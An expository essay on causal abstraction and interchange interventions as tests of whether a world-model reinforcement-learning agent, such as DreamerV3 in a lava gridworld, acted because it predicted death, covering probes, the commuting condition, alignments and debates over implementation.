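# Causal Abstraction and Interchange Interventions as Tests of Why an Agent Acted

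## World-model agents, causal models and interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a short causal explanation faithfully simplifies a complicated system. Interchange interventions are experiments that test such an explanation on a neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value it takes on another input. Together, the theory and the experiments let researchers check claims about why an artificial agent acted as it did.

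*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) uses five-by-five grids, each with one goal square and one lava square, on which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the lava, and either event ends the episode. Suppose a trained agent walks up to the lava and then goes around it, and an onlooker says, "The agent avoided the lava because it predicted death."

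The sentence is right only if some part of the agent's internal state represents the prediction that it will die if it walks on. That part must take one value when lava lies ahead and another when the way is clear. The move must also depend on it, so that without the prediction the agent would have walked straight on, even with the lava in full view. We need this last dependence to justify the word "because". Most of the difficulty is in establishing it, since nobody sees the agent face the lava without the prediction unless somebody arranges it.

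### Inside a world-model agent

A world-model agent learns to predict how its environment changes and uses the predictions to plan or to train its policy (its rule for choosing actions). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and ordinary policies, on the view that a policy implicitly contains a model. The lava sentence requires the narrower sense, in which a world model is a component whose job is prediction.

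DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023), is a convenient example, and *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark, still treats its family as representative. At each time step $t$, an encoder turns the observation, such as an image of the grid, into a vector $z_t$, while a recurrent network updates a memory $h_t$ using the previous state and action. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state, a vector of numbers that summarises the agent's situation. Separate small networks use this state to estimate the reward, reconstruct the observation, and estimate a "continue" flag, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends.

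Another predictor estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so the world model can generate a sequence of predicted states, called an imagined rollout, without new observations from the environment. During training, the actor (the network that maps a latent state to an action) chooses actions inside these rollouts, a critic network estimates the reward that will follow, and the actor is updated to favour actions that lead to more reward. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, the actor chooses each action from the current latent state without lookahead. Other world-model agents search through imagined futures before each action, so one should look for the prediction in a different place in those agents.

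### Causal models, and setting a value as opposed to seeing it

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state it formally as a list of variables, a range of possible values for each, and one function per variable. The lava case needs only three variables, each 0 or 1:

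- $L$: there is lava in the square ahead.
- $D$: the agent predicts that stepping forward means death.
- $T$: the agent turns aside.

The onlooker's sentence then becomes two rules, $D = L$ and $T = D$, which make up the prediction account. A rival, the reflex account, has $D = L$ and $T = L$. In this account the agent still forms the prediction, but it turns because it has learned to turn when it sees red squares, and the prediction has no effect on the move.

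Without an intervention, the two accounts predict the same values. All three variables are 0 when clear floor is ahead and 1 when lava is ahead, so even reading $D$ directly would not distinguish the accounts.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its rule says, and lets the rest follow. In the formal version one replaces the variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function as it was. This differs from observing the same value. Someone who observes $D = 0$ can conclude that the way is clear, because the rule $D = L$ connects the two. Someone who sets $D$ to 0 learns nothing about the lava, which stays where it is. The accounts now come apart:

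| Situation | $T$ in the prediction account | $T$ in the reflex account |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor, no intervention on $D$ | 0 | 0 |
| Lava ahead, no intervention on $D$ | 1 | 1 |
| Lava ahead, $D$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear floor, $D$ set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causation on this idea. As Millière and Buckner (2024) summarise it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probabilities, while all other variables stay fixed. By that standard, the prediction $D$ in the reflex account is not a direct cause of the move, because no setting of $D$ changes the move when the lava is held fixed.

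A neural network is itself a causal model whose variables are its inputs, internal activations and outputs, and whose rules are arithmetic. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues point out, all the causal facts about it are already known, and an experimenter can read and set every variable exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. But a person can't understand the network from millions of rules, so researchers pair it, as the low-level model, with a short account such as the three variables above. Roughly, the account is an abstraction of the network when matching interventions on both give matching results.

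### What behaviour leaves open

Without access to the agent's internals, a tester can only change the situation. In the table, that means changing $L$, and the two accounts predict the same move for either value of $L$. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that a language model's input-output behaviour is weak evidence about its mechanism, because memorised patterns and a real skill can produce the same answers.

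Behavioural tests can still eliminate some rival explanations. The lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) has a bridge across a lava lake, and the test map shifts the bridge by one square from its position in training. An agent that had learned a fixed sequence of steps would look careful throughout training but might walk into the lava on the test map.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Get the coin", "go right" and "head for the wall at the end" had all fitted the training behaviour equally well, and it took further experiments to rule out the wall explanation in favour of "go right". Each test distinguishes only between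 the explanations that researchers thought to compare. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) later examined the internal state of CoinRun agents and found signs that it does not represent the coin at all.

There is a serious argument that behaviour reveals more than this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues goals made of up to $n$ successive sub-goals and whose chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable. They prove that its choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ in its environment, with an error of at most

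$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent receives either-or goals, and each choice it makes indicates which outcome is more probable. For an even chance ($P = 0.5$), a perfect agent ($\delta = 0$) and goals of depth 51, the bound is 0.1. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim beyond fully observed settings.

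This result supports the lava sentence less than it seems to. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such conclusion follows for an agent that is competent only at goals it must reach with its next action, and sidestepping an adjacent lava square requires only that competence. They add that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model but leaves open what the agent uses it for, which is what the onlooker's claim is about.

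Writing an explanation in causal form does not help either if the explanation rests only on behaviour. *CausalXRL* (2026) fits causal graphs to recordings of trained agents and describes the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover the agent's internal reasoning.

### What a probe leaves open

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact, such as "lava ahead", from the latent state. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained probes on two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and simple linear probes recovered the objects' positions and the score. When Zhang shifted the hidden states along the directions the probes had found, the models' predictions shifted correspondingly, so the predictions depend on that information. The experiment did not test whether an agent's choices would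 also depend on it.

Probe accuracy shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond: a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that networks can contain unused information simply because it is left over from earlier processing.

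World-model agents are especially likely to encode information that a probe can find but the actor doesn't use. DreamerV3's latent state is trained to reconstruct the whole observation, so a probe should find the lava there whether or not the actor uses that information. The continue predictor is in effect a built-in probe for death. It takes the same latent state as the actor, but its accuracy would not show what caused the actor's choice.

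Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could decode with what affected the output in one vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), which they had tuned to count black shapes. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but overwriting that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly. But when Huang and Chang took the activations of a shape that appeared in both images and moved them from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the network's answer changed from one to two. A probe can therefore miss information that the network uses, as well as find information that it does not use.

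One small network and 20 pairs of synthetic images cannot show how common the mismatch is, but other studies have found it too. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer from the last layer on trials where the model had chosen the wrong one, with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Many task variables could be decoded from its states, but the directions that the probes found had no privileged causal role. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with demonstrating in 2021 that probes can score highly on properties that a model does not need for its task.

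The lava sentence also requires more than a legible "lava ahead", because death is the predicted result of a move, and a world model can represent the present well while predicting the results of moves badly. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three trained copies of a world model on a simulated running cheetah. A probe could read the body's speed from the latent state in all three, but their predictions of how an action would change that speed five steps later were worse than a forecast of no change. Five copies of a different model did much better, but still fell short of what the probe could read from the real outcomes.

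### Copying a value from one run into another

To test whether the network uses this information, an experimenter has to make the same interventions on the network that the last two rows of the table show for $D$. But $D$ is a single switch, whereas the network has only vectors of numbers, and nobody knows in advance which numbers mean "no death ahead". The experimenter can instead take those numbers from the network itself.

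Millière and Buckner describe the procedure on a language model. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the internal activations. The model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The experimenter then reruns the Germany prompt, replacing one component's activation with the stored value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component holds information the answer depends on. This technique is called activation patching or interchange intervention, among other names. The input the network runs on (here the Germany prompt) is called the base, and the input that supplies the copied value (the France prompt) is called the source.

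For the lava agent, the base is a situation with lava ahead, and the source is one where the floor ahead is clear. The experimenter copies from the source into the base only the part of the latent state thought to carry the predicted death, and leaves the rest unchanged, including whatever represents the lava itself. If the prediction account is right, the agent should then walk into the lava. If the base and source are swapped, it should turn away from clear floor.

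Either outcome has more than one possible explanation. If the agent walks into the lava, it may have lost its representation of the lava along with its prediction of death, in which case a reflex to avoid lava would explain the result equally well. If the agent still turns aside, it may not use the prediction, or the experimenter may have copied the wrong part of its internal state.

The choice of what to measure after an intervention also matters. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found a direction in the memory of a small DreamerV3-style model that tracks whether its recent predictions have gone badly. Replacing the value along that direction with values from other real states changed the probe's score by −0.761, which was extreme compared with the results for a set of random directions. But a probe that reads along a direction will almost certainly react when the value there changes,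 and the recordings came from a policy that moved at random, so the result provides little evidence about any agent's choices. It remains unsettled which results of such copying support which explanation.

Pearl, Spirtes, Woodward and others developed the modern notion of an intervention on a causal model around 2000. From 2017 on, Rubenstein and colleagues and Beckers and Halpern published theories of when one causal model abstracts another, although Geiger and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Iwasaki and Simon in 1994. Scientists have used these theories to study weather patterns and human brains. From 2020, Geiger and others applied them to neural networks, using interchange interventions as the experimental tool. *Causal Abstraction* restates about ten existing interpretability methods, including activation patching, in the theory's terms.

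## Stating a reason for an action as a causal model, and when that model holds

An experiment on the agent's internals can support the explanation "it predicted death" only if some result could have counted against it, so the experimenter has to write the explanation down first, in a form that the results could contradict. The earlier model of lava, prediction and turn was too small for this, because in it lava always meant death and the agent never faced lava that it had no reason to avoid. Suppose the grid also contains fireproof boots, and an agent that wears them can cross lava unharmed. Let $L$ be 1 if there is lava in the square ahead, $B$ be 1 if the agent is wearing the boots, and $T$ be 1 if it turns aside.

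Three accounts could explain a turn:

- In the prediction account, the agent combines the two facts into a forecast of death, $D$, which is 1 when $L = 1$ and $B = 0$ and is otherwise 0. It turns if and only if $D = 1$.
- In the two-fact account, the agent keeps one internal record of the lava, $R_L$, and another of the boots, $R_B$. It turns if and only if $R_L = 1$ and $R_B = 0$, and nothing inside it stands for death.
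- In the reflex account, the agent turns if and only if $L = 1$. The boots make no difference.

| Situation | $T$ in the prediction account | $T$ in the two-fact account | $T$ in the reflex account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor, no boots | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear floor, boots | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lava ahead, no boots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lava ahead, boots | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The prediction account and the two-fact account agree in every row, because substituting the rule for $D$ into $T = D$ gives the two-fact rule. The rows cover all four possible situations, so watching the agent for longer cannot distinguish the two accounts. The reflex account differs from them only when the agent faces lava while wearing boots, so a tester who never gives the agent boots sees only situations in which all three accounts agree.

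The boots test is easy to run and can eliminate the reflex account without inspecting the network's internals. But the rule for $D$ must be written down before the test. If the agent turns away from lava while wearing boots, a defender of the prediction account can reply that the agent did predict death and was wrong about the boots. That reply changes the rule for $D$ to $D = L$, which gives a different account with exactly the same behaviour as the reflex account.

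The two records in the two-fact account matter for a similar reason. Without them, the account would contain only $L$, $B$ and $T$, and any agent that behaved correctly would satisfy it, regardless of how it worked internally.

### The commuting condition

Geiger and colleagues give a condition for when two causal models are consistent descriptions of the same thing. Call the network $M$ and the account $M^*$, and write $M_I$ for the network under an intervention $I$. $\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)$ is the state in which the network ends up once every rule has run, with one value for each input, internal unit and output. Two maps connect the models. The map $\tau$ takes a complete state of the network to a complete state of the account, which here means a value for each of $L$, $B$, $D$ and $T$. The map $\omega$ takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on the account. The condition is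 that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})$$

for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the condition as two routes that start at the same point and must end in the same place. On one route, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it, and translates the result with $\tau$. On the other, the experimenter translates the intervention with $\omega$, applies it to the account, and runs the account. Mathematicians say that a diagram with this property commutes, which gives the condition its name.

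To apply the condition to the prediction account, suppose a researcher believes that a group of numbers in the latent state, $C$, encodes the forecast of death. The agent faces lava without boots, and the intervention $I$ fixes $C$ at a value that $\tau$ translates as "no death". Applying $\tau$ after the network has run gives $L = 1$, $B = 0$ and $D = 0$, with $T$ determined by what the agent did. Setting $D$ to 0 in the account, as $\omega(I)$ specifies, gives $L = 1$, $B = 0$, $D = 0$ and $T = 0$. The two results are equal only if the agent walks into the lava. If it turns aside even once, the condition fails for this account and this choice of $C$.

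The account fixes the move in twelve such cases:

| Situation | $T$ with $D$ left alone | $T$ with $D$ set to 0 | $T$ with $D$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear floor, no boots | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clear floor, boots | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lava ahead, no boots | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lava ahead, boots | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Watching the agent checks only the column in which $D$ is left alone. The other eight cases need an intervention on $C$, and each covers many interventions, because many values of $C$ translate to the same value of $D$. The agent may represent "no death" one way on a clear floor and a slightly different way when standing at the lava's edge in boots. If both count as $D = 0$, then for the causal model to hold, fixing $C$ at either value must make the agent walk into the lava without boots.

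The maps $\tau$ and $\omega$ must both be surjective, so every state of the account corresponds to some state of the network, and every intervention on the account to some intervention on the network. If no internal value translated to $D = 1$, for example, the account would include a value that no intervention on the network could produce. Both maps may be partial, so $\tau$ can be undefined for internal values that never arise. The map $\omega$ must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and more, their translations must stand in the same relation.

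*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced the condition, including the order requirement, under the name "exact transformation". Its models include random noise, so both routes end in a probability distribution. One of its examples shows what goes wrong without the order requirement. Two quantities in the detailed model always cancel, so their sum is 0 unless someone intervenes. An $\omega$ that ignores order can then match "do nothing" in the detailed model with "set the sum to 0" in the simple one, and the equation still holds.

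Their motivating example was total cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and got contradictory results from their experiments. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, so two diets could raise the total equally while one helps the patient and the other harms them. Setting total cholesterol to a given level therefore has no single effect, and no choice of $\tau$ and $\omega$ can fix a model that assumes it does.

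### Matches that should not count

Beckers and Halpern argued that exact transformation is too permissive. One of their examples, adapted to the lava case, compares two models. In the first, the forecast $D$ causes the turn $T$, so $T = D$. In the second, $D$ and $T$ are unconnected and have separate outside causes. Suppose that the only interventions allowed on the unconnected model set $D$ and $T$ to the same value, and that $\omega$ matches "set both to 1" with "set $D$ to 1" in the connected model. Every allowed intervention then gives the same result in both models, so each is an exact transformation of the other. An experimenter who always set the forecast and the turn together would therefore seem to confirm that the forecast causes the turn, even if the two were unconnected.

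The false confirmation arises because $\omega$ can be chosen separately from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern instead derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. An intervention on the network counts as "set $D$ to 0" only if the network states compatible with it translate to exactly the account states in which $D = 0$. In the example, $\tau$ leaves both values unchanged, so a network intervention that sets both can match only an account intervention that sets both, and the false confirmation no longer occurs.

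They also required $\tau$ to be surjective, which Rubenstein and colleagues had not. Without this requirement, someone could add a variable called "fear" to the account, define $\tau$ so that the variable is on in every state of the network, and write any rules for what happens when it is off, because no experiment on the network could contradict them.

Beckers and Halpern then defined a series of stricter relations. In a strong abstraction, every possible intervention on the account has a counterpart in the network. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the account also has its own, non-overlapping group of low-level variables. They conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. Constructive abstraction has been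 more useful for explaining an agent because it ties each variable to a place where an experimenter can intervene. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied it to neural networks.

### Assigning parts of the network to the account

An alignment specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable of the account. Geiger and colleagues define it as a division of the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, together with a set of maps. Each variable of the account gets a non-empty group, and a leftover group, possibly empty, contains the network variables that the account ignores. For each variable of the account, a map takes the values of its group to values of that variable. For the prediction account, the alignment might assign the group $C$ to $D$, and the map for $C$ would determine which values of $C$ count as $D = 1$.

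An alignment determines $\tau$, and through it $\omega$. The account is a constructive abstraction of the network under that alignment if the commuting condition holds for this $\tau$ and $\omega$. A claim such as "the agent turns because $D = 1$" is therefore incomplete without an alignment, and a failed test counts against the claim and the alignment together.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations.

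Dropping variables, also called marginalization, removes some of the network's variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. When DreamerV3 chooses a move, the actor uses nothing from the network that reconstructs the image, so an account of the move can drop that network. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that it is safe to drop variables that affect nothing else in the model and, if the model has no loops, variables on which nobody intervenes. The second rule covers the layers between $C$ and the final action, as long as nobody intervenes on them.

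Merging variables means treating several of them as one. If the forecast of death is spread over forty numbers in the latent state, the account represents all forty with a single variable $D$. This fails when the merged variables have different effects, as the two kinds of cholesterol do. Suppose an account merged lava and boots into a count, $L + B$. The count is 1 both for an agent facing lava without boots and for an agent in boots on a clear floor, but only the first agent turns. Rubenstein and colleagues give a case in which merging works. In a linear model, one can replace a set of causes with their average if each has the same total effect on the variables downstream.

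Merging values keeps the variable but makes its scale coarser. The agent's forecast may be a probability of death of 0.03 or 0.97, while the account has only 0 and 1. The account still holds if the agent treats all forecasts above some threshold alike. It fails if the agent will accept a 0.6 probability of death for a large reward but refuse a 0.97 probability, because two forecasts that both count as $D = 1$ lead to different moves.

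A small network in *Causal Abstraction* illustrates all three operations and how easily the last one can go too far. The network outputs the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its intermediate units are $Y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $Y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $Y_3 = x_1 + x_2$, and the output is half their sum. For inputs 7 and 4, the units are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues drop $Y_3$, merge $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ into a pair, and reduce the pair to one bit that records whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$. This leaves a rule that a person might have written, which outputs $x_1$ if the bit is 1 and $x_2$ otherwise.

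This rule is not a constructive abstraction of the network, although they present it as one. If the network runs on 2 and 9 with the pair fixed at $(5, 0)$, its value for 7 and 2, it outputs half of $5 + 0 + 11$, or 8. The pair $(5, 0)$ translates to a bit of 1, so the rule outputs $x_1$, which is 2. The outputs differ because the bit records only which number is larger, while the network's output also depends on the size of the gap. Without interventions, the rule is right for every pair of inputs, so observation alone would not reveal the problem.

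Merging can also hide the difference between the lava accounts. Suppose an agent works exactly as the two-fact account describes, and we assign both of its records to $D$ as one group, counting $R_L = 1$, $R_B = 0$ as $D = 1$ and the other three combinations as $D = 0$. If the experimenter always sets the whole group at once, every result matches the prediction account, even though the agent doesn't forecast death. The results stop matching when the experimenter sets one record alone. On a clear floor, setting $R_L$ to 1 makes the agent turn if it has no boots on, but it still walks straight ahead if it does. The prediction account has no counterpart to an intervention that amounts to $D = 1$ in one situation and $D = 0$ in another.

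The set of interventions the experimenter allows is part of the claim. Rubenstein and colleagues note that the transformations in all their own examples would no longer be exact under a larger set of interventions. To separate the prediction account from the two-fact account, the experimenter has to intervene on parts of the group as well as the whole. One way is to combine records from two safe situations. The two-fact agent receives the lava record from a moment when it stood at lava in boots, and the boots record from a moment when it stood on clear floor without them. It then turns aside, though it would have walked on in both original situations. If the group held only a forecast, one would not expect a mixture of two "no death" values to produce a turn.

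### How fine the reason should be

More than one account can satisfy the condition for the same network. Any model is an exact transformation of itself, so the full list of the network's millions of rules passes trivially. Many accounts that are less detailed than that list but more detailed than the four-variable one also pass. Rubenstein and colleagues say that they have no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and that there is no such thing as a "correct" model.

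Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a crimson target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was crimson" is misleading, because it suggests that the pigeon would not have pecked at a scarlet target, when it would have. "Because the target was red" has the right breadth. In Yablo's terms, a cause should be proportional to its effect.

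The crimson explanation can go wrong in two ways. If its variable has only the values "crimson" and "not crimson", it merges scarlet with green, and the commuting condition fails when the pigeon is shown scarlet. If the variable lists every shade separately, the condition holds, but the list contains distinctions that make no difference to the pecking. The commuting condition therefore rules out accounts that are too coarse, provided the tests cover the cases they wrongly merge, but a proportionality requirement is needed to rule out accounts that are too fine.

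"It predicted death" could be too specific an explanation. In the five-by-five grids, lava both ends the episode and gives a reward of −1. If we add a puddle that gives a reward of −1 but leaves the agent alive, and the agent avoids it too, then "death or no death" fails the condition because it groups the puddle with clear floor. The proportional reason is "it predicted a loss". If the agent walks through the puddle but still avoids lava, "a loss" is too coarse and "death" passes. On maps without puddles, the two reasons pass or fail together. They can still refer to different parts of a world-model agent, since DreamerV3 estimates the reward and the end of the episode with separate networks. To conclude that an agent acted because it predicted death, an experimenter needs to include puddles or something similar in the test.

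### When the parts overlap

The assumption that the groups don't overlap is strong. In an example from Beckers and Halpern, one model describes a falling object by its velocity, height and mass, and a more abstract model describes it by its kinetic and potential energy. Mass enters both energies, so it belongs to neither group alone, and an intervention on mass by itself has no fixed counterpart among the energies. The abstraction holds only if the experimenter never intervenes on mass alone and instead sets all three quantities at once.

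Neural networks usually encode several variables in the same activations. For example, an agent's forecast of death may lie along a diagonal direction through activations that also encode its distance from the goal. If an experimenter overwrites those activations, the distance changes along with the forecast.

Geiger and colleagues' main addition to the theory deals with this case. Earlier work had mostly used interventions that replace a variable's rule with a constant. Zhang (2024), in the short survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, credits Massidda and colleagues with introducing interventions that substitute a different rule, in 2023. Geiger and colleagues allow any operation that takes the old rules and returns new ones, which they call an interventional. In one of their examples, the operation changes the tens digit of a whole number to 4 and leaves the other digits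 as they were. The resulting number still depends on the old rule, but the operation behaves as if the tens digit were a separate variable set to 4.

Geiger and colleagues require operations to share two properties of ordinary interventions. The order of interventions on different variables makes no difference, and when two interventions target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Setting digits has both properties. Flipping a bit lacks the second, because flipping twice restores the original value, whereas overriding the first flip would leave the bit flipped. They call a set of operations with both properties an intervention algebra, and prove that such a set works exactly like ordinary interventions on some other list of variables.

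That other list can come from a change of coordinates. In another of their examples, a model stores two bits in two numbers after rotating them by 20 degrees, so each stored number mixes both bits. An experimenter who overwrites one stored number disturbs both bits. Rotating the numbers back recovers the two bits, and the experimenter can then set each one separately. Geiger and colleagues call such a one-to-one redescription a bijective translation. It loses no information, and the models before and after it describe the same causal system.

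There is evidence that trained networks need this step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two answers. Geiger's group had earlier trained a network on this task and looked for groups of units that represented the two checks, but found none. Rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer was enough to reveal the checks.

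The full condition for the lava account is therefore that it is a constructive abstraction of some permitted redescription of the network. Trained networks seldom meet this condition exactly, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) and later papers develop graded versions that measure how far the two routes diverge.

### Whether meeting the condition is enough

If the prediction account passes all of these tests, Geiger, Harding and Icard's view implies that the agent does compute a forecast of death and act on it, at least in the sense of implementing that computation. They hold that a system implements a computation if and only if the computation, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of a translation of the system, relative to some class of permitted translations.

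Their argument rests on Woodward's interventionist view of what causal explanation is for. On this view, someone who has an explanation can say what would have happened if things had been different and could, at least in principle, control the outcome. If the condition holds, one can use the account to answer every question about what would have happened that can be put in its terms, and the experimenter can set $D$ in the network so that the account's other variables change only through $D$'s effects. They find it hard to see what more one could want from an explanation of a single, precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time.

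Their own best counterexample is a circuit for the task with the two pairs, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One unit checks the first pair but has no effect on the output. A second unit works out the whole answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No unit checks the second pair, but that check can be recovered from the other two values, because the second pair matches exactly when the first check and the final answer agree. The circuit's two values can therefore be translated one-to-one into the two checks, and under this translation the circuit implements the natural algorithm, which checks each pair and compares the results. But setting the first check to 1 in the translated circuit requires fixing the idle unit at 1 and also rewriting the second unit's rule so that it depends only on the second pair. Many people feel that this circuit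 does not really run the natural algorithm. The problem is general, since Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions and with no limit on the translations, every network implements every algorithm that matches its behaviour.

A similar doubt arises in the lava case, even when the translation is simple. The prediction account contains the rule $T = D$, so a careless experimenter can let $D$ be the last unit that encodes the decision to turn. In any agent that behaves correctly and has such a unit, the unit is 1 when there is lava and no boots, and otherwise 0. Setting it to 0 sends the agent into the lava, and setting it to 1 turns the agent away from clear floor. All twelve cases in the table then match the prediction account, even in an agent that works by the two-fact rule. Deciding to turn is different from predicting death, but the account's structure does not distinguish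 them because "death" is only a label on a variable.

Philosophers who think that implementation requires more have this sort of gap in mind. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the position to Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" and to Michael Rescorla, who holds that a system that implements a computation must, in many important cases, have states with the same meanings as the computation's. Others would allow only natural translations, or would determine what the internal states represent on independent grounds before asking what they compute. Some, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject the premise that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation.

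The account itself can include part of this demand. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria for saying that an internal state represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. A decision unit meets the first two, since it carries information about death and the agent uses it. We can separate a forecast from a decision by giving $D$ a second effect. Let $F$ be 1 if the world model predicts that the episode continues after one imagined step, and add the rule $F = 1 - D$. Changing a forecast of death should change $F$, but changing the decision unit should not, so an account that assigns $D$ to the decision unit now fails the commuting condition.

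The criterion that the state can be wrong is harder to meet when an account can include extra rules. Suppose the agent also turns away from a harmless red carpet. The prediction account does not fit this agent exactly, because it implies that the agent would walk on. An account with the rule "$D = 1$ if there is lava and no boots, or if there is a red carpet" fits perfectly, and in that account the agent makes no mistake. Saying that the agent mistook the carpet for lava and wrongly predicted death therefore requires preferring a simpler account that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence. They suggest that the simpler account may predict better in general, or that the system may treat the deviation as an error and tend to correct it.

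Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the dispute by separating implementation from explanation. They keep the permissive definition of implementation and concede that many true claims of implementation explain very little. People usually want to know what a system will do in untried situations or after further training, rather than to understand one fixed behaviour. The three argue that this requires the variables to sit in states native to how the system works, so that new inputs reach the same variables. A child who has solved the task with faces and shapes should also solve it with arrows if the child has a general check for sameness. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence from Huang and others (2025) that locating an algorithm's variables in a model by linear translations helps to predict how the model handles variants of the task.

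The two camps disagree less in practice than their argument suggests, because both would want more than the twelve cases before accepting the sentence "it turned because it predicted death". A follower of Fodor would say that an agent without the right representation never ran the prediction account, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard would say that it ran the account in a thin sense that explains little about the agent. Their more permissive definition has the advantage that an experimenter can test it as it stands, then add each further demand as another rule or another situation.

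A further test is to add a new hazard to the map, such as a cliff or a pool of acid, of a kind that the agent's world model has learned is fatal but that was not used to find $C$. If $C$ represents a prediction of death, it should take a value that counts as $D = 1$ at the edge of the cliff, and fixing it at a "no death" value should make the agent walk off. If $C$ responds only to lava, the prediction account may still hold on every map with lava and boots, but the proportional reason for the turn is that the agent predicted burning, or perhaps only that it saw lava and no boots.

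## Finding where the agent's prediction enters its choice

An alignment has to assign some part of the network to $D$, the forecast of death. The search for that part can start with the agent's published design, which shows which quantities the agent computes before it moves and which of them can affect the move. World-model agents differ in which quantities these are, so the lava sentence can mean different things for different agents.

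### What DreamerV3 computes when it acts

DreamerV3's continue flag $\hat{c}_t$ (0 if the episode ends) does not influence the agent's next move, although it looks like the obvious candidate for $D$.

In the causal graph of a single decision, as Hafner and colleagues describe it, the latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ leads to the actor's probabilities for each action, and the agent samples its move from those. The same state also leads to the predicted reward, the flag $\hat{c}_t$ and the reconstructed image, but none of these has an arrow to the action probabilities. Setting $\hat{c}_t$ to 0 or 1 would therefore leave the probabilities unchanged, so by Woodward's standard the flag is not a cause of the move.

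The flag also estimates whether the episode continues at the current state, not after the next move, and an agent standing next to lava is still alive. To predict whether stepping forward would be fatal, the world model would have to advance its memory one step with "forward" as the action, predict the next $z$, and compute the flag from the result. DreamerV3 does this in training, but not when it acts.

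In training, the flag matters a great deal. The actor and the world model generate imagined rollouts with a prediction horizon of 16 steps, and the agent scores each step by its estimated return,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is the flag, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate of later reward, and $\gamma = 0.997$ is the discount on future reward. $\lambda$ sets how much the score relies on the rest of the rollout rather than the critic. When the flag is 0, every term after $r_t$ is 0.

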